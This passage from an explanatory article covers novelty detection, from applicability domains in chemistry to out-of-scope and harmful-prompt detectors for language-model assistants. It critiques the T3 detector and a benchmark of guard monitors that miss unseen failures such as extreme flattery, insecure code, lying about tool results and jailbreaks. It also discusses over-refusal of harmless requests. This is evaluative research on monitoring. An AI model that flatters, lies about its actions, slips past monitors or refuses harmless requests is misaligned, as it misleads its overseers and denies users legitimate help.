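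| Convex hull | Those inside the smallest convex region around the training chemicals | No |
| Distance from the centre | Those close enough to the average training chemical | Yes |
| Density | Those in regions where training chemicals are common enough | Yes |

A common distance measure is leverage. With one descriptor x and n training chemicals, it is

h(x) = 1/n + (x − m)² / Σ(xᵢ − m)²,

where m is the mean of the training values xᵢ. By a common rule of thumb, a chemical is outside the domain if its leverage exceeds 3p/n, where p is the number of fitted parameters, here two. Suppose the training values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A new chemical with a value of 6 has a leverage of 1.1, below the limit of 1.2, so the leverage test accepts it and the range test rejects it. After we add ten copies of the chemical at 3, the limit falls to 0.4 and the leverage at 6 only to 0.97, so the test now rejects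 that chemical. It also rejects the training chemicals at 1 and 5, which have a leverage of 0.47. The range test gives the same answers as before.

Checking ranges can miss a molecule whose weight and fat solubility are each ordinary but whose combination of the two is unlike anything in the training set. A chemical may also pass every test on its descriptors but be toxic through a mechanism that none of the training chemicals share. The descriptors then leave out the difference that matters, as with the network that couldn't tell dogs from cats.

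### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act has no rule as specific as the one in REACH. Article 15 will require high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as "backup or fail-safe plans". Article 14 will require designs that let human overseers monitor the system with the aim of "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The overseers must also be able to disregard the system's output, and the design must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

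None of these provisions mentions OOD detection or requires a system to reject unfamiliar inputs. A developer could offer a novelty test as evidence of robustness, but would still have to show that the fallback works. Research by regulators' scientists doesn't create such a requirement either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), some of whom are researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, combine OOD detection with control charts, which factories use to tell ordinary variation from a real change. The paper is not official guidance for manufacturers.

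A developer can also reduce the number of unfamiliar inputs by restricting where people may use the system. Hodge and colleagues describe run-time limits that keep a system within its design domain but make it useful in fewer places.

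## Refusing requests outside a language-model system's domain

A language-model system can have two different reasons to refuse a request. The request may be unlike those the developers built the system for, or answering it may cause harm. Suppose a bank runs an assistant that customers talk to in ordinary language. Each reason can apply without the other:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Move 100 dollars into my savings | Empty my aunt's account before she notices |
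| Unfamiliar | Tell me last night's football scores | Write a threatening letter to my neighbour |

A novelty test can at best separate the rows of this table, but a harm policy requires separating the columns. The assistant's developers can reasonably reject the whole second row, because customers can look up football scores elsewhere. This will also block many harmful requests, but it won't protect the aunt, because transfers are one of the assistant's normal tasks. Rejecting unfamiliar requests makes much less sense for a general-purpose assistant, because users keep finding new harmless things to ask for.

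### Out-of-scope requests to task assistants

A task assistant sorts each request into one of a fixed list of intents, the actions a user might want, such as checking a balance. Rejecting requests that match none of them is called out-of-scope detection. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test that researchers still use, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests. Crowd workers wrote both kinds in the same way, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising where a request came from. Collecting the out-of-scope requests took some effort, because only about 69% of those written to be out of scope really were.

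The best classifier at the time, BERT, labelled 96% of in-scope requests correctly. With a threshold on its highest probability, it rejected only 52% of the out-of-scope ones. The highest rejection rate of any system was 66%, achieved by one trained on 250 out-of-scope examples. Larson and colleagues considered false acceptance the worse error, because the assistant then gives a completely wrong response, while a false rejection only prompts the user to try again.

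In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) combined a small intent classifier with a larger language model for an assistant that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. The system uses the classifier's prediction unless a novelty score is too high, in which case the larger model chooses between the classifier's three best guesses and "out of scope". The researchers trained the larger model without out-of-scope requests by pairing ordinary requests with three wrong intents and making "out of scope" the right answer.

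When the larger model checked every request from the assistant's real users, this training raised the share of out-of-scope requests it caught from 40% to 70%. About half of the requests it rejected were in scope, both before and after training. Overall results were slightly better when the larger model checked only requests with high novelty scores, which also takes less computation.

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) puts a domain-based gate in front of the classifier. A small network called an encoder turns each training request into a list of numbers, which gives its position in a feature space. The method divides each intent's requests into two clusters and draws a boundary around each. The gate accepts any request inside at least one boundary. Each boundary's radius is the average distance from the cluster's centre plus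 a multiple of the standard deviation, so extra copies of an example can still move the boundary.

They hid some of CLINC150's intents during training and treated requests for those as out of scope. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of rejections that are right with the share of out-of-scope requests rejected. The gate scored 95.0 with a quarter of the intents known, 92.0 with half and 87.1 with three quarters, ahead of every method they compared it with. The 95.0 is less impressive than it looks because three quarters of the intents were unknown in that test, so a gate that rejected everything would have scored about 86.

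The system was also worse at handling in-scope requests. With three quarters of the intents known, its average F1 on those intents was 66.3, compared with 89.0 for the best competing method. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers behind the gate, but the gate probably contributed too. They set the radius on CLINC150 at the average distance plus half a standard deviation. If distances are roughly normally distributed, about 31% of a cluster's own training requests lie outside that boundary, though some may fall inside another cluster's boundary.

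These scores don't show how much the field has improved since 2019, because the unfamiliar requests are different. Larson and colleagues had criticised tests that use hidden classes because those classes form a few coherent groups unlike the familiar data. Their own out-of-scope requests covered a wider range and were often close in topic to the in-scope ones.

### How Trust The Typical works

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) use a novelty test to detect harm. Their method, T3, learns only from safe prompts and treats anything sufficiently different as a potential threat. The name refers to the typical set, the region where samples from a distribution actually fall. They argue that lists of known attacks are always incomplete, and that attacks have to depart from ordinary language to work. The second argument is weak for plain harmful requests, which need no unusual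 wording.

The method has five steps:

1. Collect about 40,000 safe prompts, mostly from public collections of instructions for AI assistants.
2. Use three text encoders to turn each prompt into three lists of numbers, and scale each list to length 1.
3. For each encoder, compute four features that compare a new prompt with the safe ones.
4. Fit a model to the 12 resulting features, using only safe prompts. One version fits a Gaussian mixture, which estimates a density, and the other fits a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary.
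5. Flag a new prompt if the fitted model finds its features too unusual.

The four features in step 3 are precision, density, recall and coverage. The first two use a ball around each safe prompt, extending to that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour. Precision is 1 if any of these balls contains the new prompt and 0 otherwise. Density is the number of balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of safe prompts. The region where precision equals 1 is a union of balls, like Duin and Pekalska's estimate of a class domain, except that each ball has its own radius.

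Recall and coverage instead use a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts being tested. Recall is the share of safe prompts inside this ball, and coverage is 1 if the ball contains any safe prompts. Precision and coverage add no information because they only show whether density and recall, respectively, are above zero.

For example, suppose that k is 1 and three safe prompts lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line. Their balls are the intervals from −1 to 1, from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 5. A new prompt at 4 lies only in the last interval, so its precision is 1 and its density is 1/3. Its recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch, so the same prompt can look familiar in one batch and unfamiliar in another. If the only other prompt is at 9.5, the ball around 4 has a radius of 5.5 and contains all three safe prompts, so recall and coverage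 are both 1. If the other prompt is at 4.5, the ball contains no safe prompts and both features are 0.

Ganguly and colleagues also prove that some of these features change on average when the tested prompts come from a different distribution than the safe ones. The theorems would apply equally to a batch of harmless prompts on a new subject.

### Density and boundary versions compared

The table gives the AUROC of both versions on eight collections of harmful text. The last column shows the best result among the other methods in the paper, which include commercial services and guard models (language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe).

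| Harmful texts | Gaussian mixture | One-class SVM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.921 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.979 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.925 | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.891 |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.837 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.889 |
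| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.853 |
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.842 |

The one-class version did better on all six of the paper's collections of toxic text, and the Gaussian mixture did better on four of the six collections of harmful requests. These results are weak evidence about density-based and domain-based methods in general, because both versions use the same 12 features and differ only in the last step. The kind of harmful text mattered more than the choice of version. T3 did very well on hate speech, but at least one other method had a higher AUROC than both versions on four of the six collections of harmful requests.

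Ganguly and colleagues emphasise a different measure, which they define as the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. They report 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson for the one-class version of T3, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for DuoGuard, a guard model they call the best baseline. In the same table, Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, has lower error rates of 51.7% and 10.7%. T3's error rate on Davidson is therefore about a third of the best rival's, a much smaller advantage than its lead over DuoGuard.

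The tables seem to report the share of harmful prompts that the system misses, rather than the share of safe prompts that it rejects. One test used 250 safe prompts and 46 attack prompts designed to look harmless. Its error of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Another test used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, and its error of 22.17% matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. If the other tables follow this pattern, T3 misses 2.0% and 3.5% of the hateful texts, which is still good detection, but at a threshold that rejects one safe prompt in 20.

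### Detecting the source instead of the harm

In most of these tests, the harmful texts come from a benchmark, while the safe ones come from T3's own mix of instructions. OffensEval and Davidson consist of social media posts, which look quite unlike instructions to an assistant even when they are polite. Both collections contain inoffensive posts, but Ganguly and colleagues don't report how often T3 flags them. If it flags most of them, it has learned to recognise social media posts rather than offensive content.

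The same problem affects the claim that T3 works in specialised fields without retraining. Its AUROC was about 0.996 for policy violations involving computer code and 0.998 for those involving human resources. But the safe prompts were general-purpose instructions, so a detector could do well by separating prompts by topic. A fair test would use harmless questions about code and human resources as the safe prompts.

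They could have avoided the problem with WildGuardMix, another collection, because it labels its prompts as harmful or not. Instead, they again took the safe prompts from their own mix and counted every prompt marked as adversarial as harmful, even if it was labelled harmless. Flagging an oddly worded but harmless prompt therefore counted as a success for T3. Even so, its AUROC on the human-labelled part was only 0.862 for the Gaussian mixture and 0.888 for the one-class version.

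They did make one comparison within a single source, using pairs of AI responses from the hh-rlhf collection in which people had preferred one response to the other. T3 and every other method they tried performed close to chance. They explain that the preferred responses already contain a lot of profanity, and that the two responses in a pair are often nearly identical. That explanation is fair, and a rejected response isn't necessarily harmful anyway. But the paper still has no clean test of whether T3 recognises harm when harmful and harmless text come from the same source.

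The dependence on batches may also inflate T3's measured accuracy. On four benchmarks, its error was 0.1% to 1.6% with all its features, but 21% to 35% with only precision and density, which don't depend on the other prompts in the batch. If a batch contains many similar hateful posts, each post's nearest neighbours are other hateful posts, so its ball is small and contains no safe prompts. A single hateful post among ordinary requests would have a larger ball, which might contain some safe prompts and make the post look familiar. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into software that serves language models and scored 32 requests at a time. They report that this slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%, but they give no detection rates for that setting.

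### Harmless requests that look risky

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, often because they resemble harmful ones. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) attributes the problem to guards that judge only the request. Blocking a risky request prevents no harm if the language model would have answered with a warning or refused the request itself.

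The OutGuard system examines a model's internal features as the model prepares a reply and predicts whether the reply will be harmful. It reportedly matches the safety of existing guards with far less over-refusal. Its training data labels a harmful request as acceptable if the model's reply was safe, so OutGuard does not learn to judge a request's novelty or apparent risk. However, it needs examples of harmful replies and may miss kinds of harm that those examples don't cover.

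Ganguly and colleagues tested over-refusal on OR-Bench, which contains safe prompts that language models tend to refuse, as well as some toxic prompts. They trained T3 on 3,500 of the benchmark's safe prompts and tested it on 1,500 others and 600 toxic prompts. Training on prompts from the benchmark removes much of the difference in source, but the test doesn't show how the version trained on general instructions would treat such prompts.

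T3's advantage largely disappeared in this test. Its AUROC was 0.911 with the Gaussian mixture and 0.934 with the one-class SVM, compared with 0.931 for DuoGuard. On the paper's main error measure, the two versions had 22.2% and 25.2%, while Llama Guard 3, another guard model, had 14.8%. These percentages are the ones that match a count of toxic prompts. If they are the share of toxic prompts accepted, the test fixes over-refusal at about 5% for each method and compares how many toxic prompts they accept, so it can't support the paper's claim that T3 reduces over-refusal by 75%.

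### Monitors on failures they never trained on

All the T3 results come from its developers. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured what simpler novelty detectors add to a guard model, but they didn't test T3. Their benchmark, MOOD, covers whole conversations, including the assistant's replies. They trained guard models on a deliberately narrow set of safe and unsafe conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about what a software tool had done.

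They then added a novelty score to the guard's score:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

One novelty score was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The other was the Mahalanobis distance between the conversation's features and those of safe training conversations. λ was set to the largest value that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so choosing it required no unfamiliar examples. Every threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

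The table shows the share of other conversations flagged by a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, a medium-sized language model. The unfamiliar safe conversations were ordinary ones that the researchers machine-translated into Swahili.

| Monitor | Familiar, unsafe | Unfamiliar, unsafe | Unfamiliar, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 90.8% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 91.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
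| Guard and Mahalanobis | 91.3% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both | 91.1% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The first row supports part of Ganguly and colleagues' argument, since a guard trained on known harms missed most of the new ones. Adding novelty scores raised average detection by at most seven percentage points. Detection of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, rose from 46% to 70% with both scores, while detection of insecure code rose from zero to 0.6%. In another family of models, a small guard with both scores had about the same average detection as a guard 20 times larger.

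A novelty test can't replace a harm policy, as the last column shows. The guard with the Mahalanobis score flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation but fewer than half of the unfamiliar harmful ones. Perplexity gave most of the improvement in detection with far fewer false alarms. When Feng and colleagues added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis score, false alarms on Swahili fell to 7.6% and average detection stayed at 44.8%.

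They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they know the conversations are harmless. That seems right for a language, which is easy to recognise and translate into. Removing them will be harder for the many small ways in which harmless requests can be unusual. They also didn't test unsafe conversations in Swahili, so the 20 examples may have made the unsafe ones look familiar too.

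The Swahili result casts doubt on another of T3's successes. Its one-class version had an AUROC of about 0.98 in each of 14 languages on one benchmark, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that harmful requests share the same detectable features in every language. But they describe the model as trained only on English, and they don't report how often it flags harmless requests in each of the other languages. It may be flagging some of the harmful requests because they aren't in English.

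### A test that separates unfamiliarity from harm

A better test would include all four kinds of request from the table about the bank and match them in other respects. The same people should write all of them, as they did for CLINC150, and each harmful request should have a harmless partner with the same topic, language and approximate length. Translating MOOD's unsafe conversations into Swahili as well would be a step in this direction. The guard with the Mahalanobis score would probably flag almost all of them, but this would not be evidence that it recognises harm, because it also flags 98.4% of the safe ones.

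Researchers would set each detector's threshold on familiar harmless requests, then report the share of requests it flags in each of the other three groups. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar harmful requests and 85% of the harmless requests paired with them. Harm can account for only five percentage points of that 90%. If the detector also flags only 3% of familiar harmful requests, it is essentially a novelty test, and the developers still need a harm policy for people like the aunt.

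The test should also score requests one at a time, or in batches with a realistic mix, such as one harmful request in a hundred. This would show how much T3 depends on seeing many harmful prompts together. For a task assistant, the test should record the reply as well as whether the assistant refuses. A list of supported tasks helps someone who wants football scores, but not the person emptying the aunt's account, whose request is already for a supported task.
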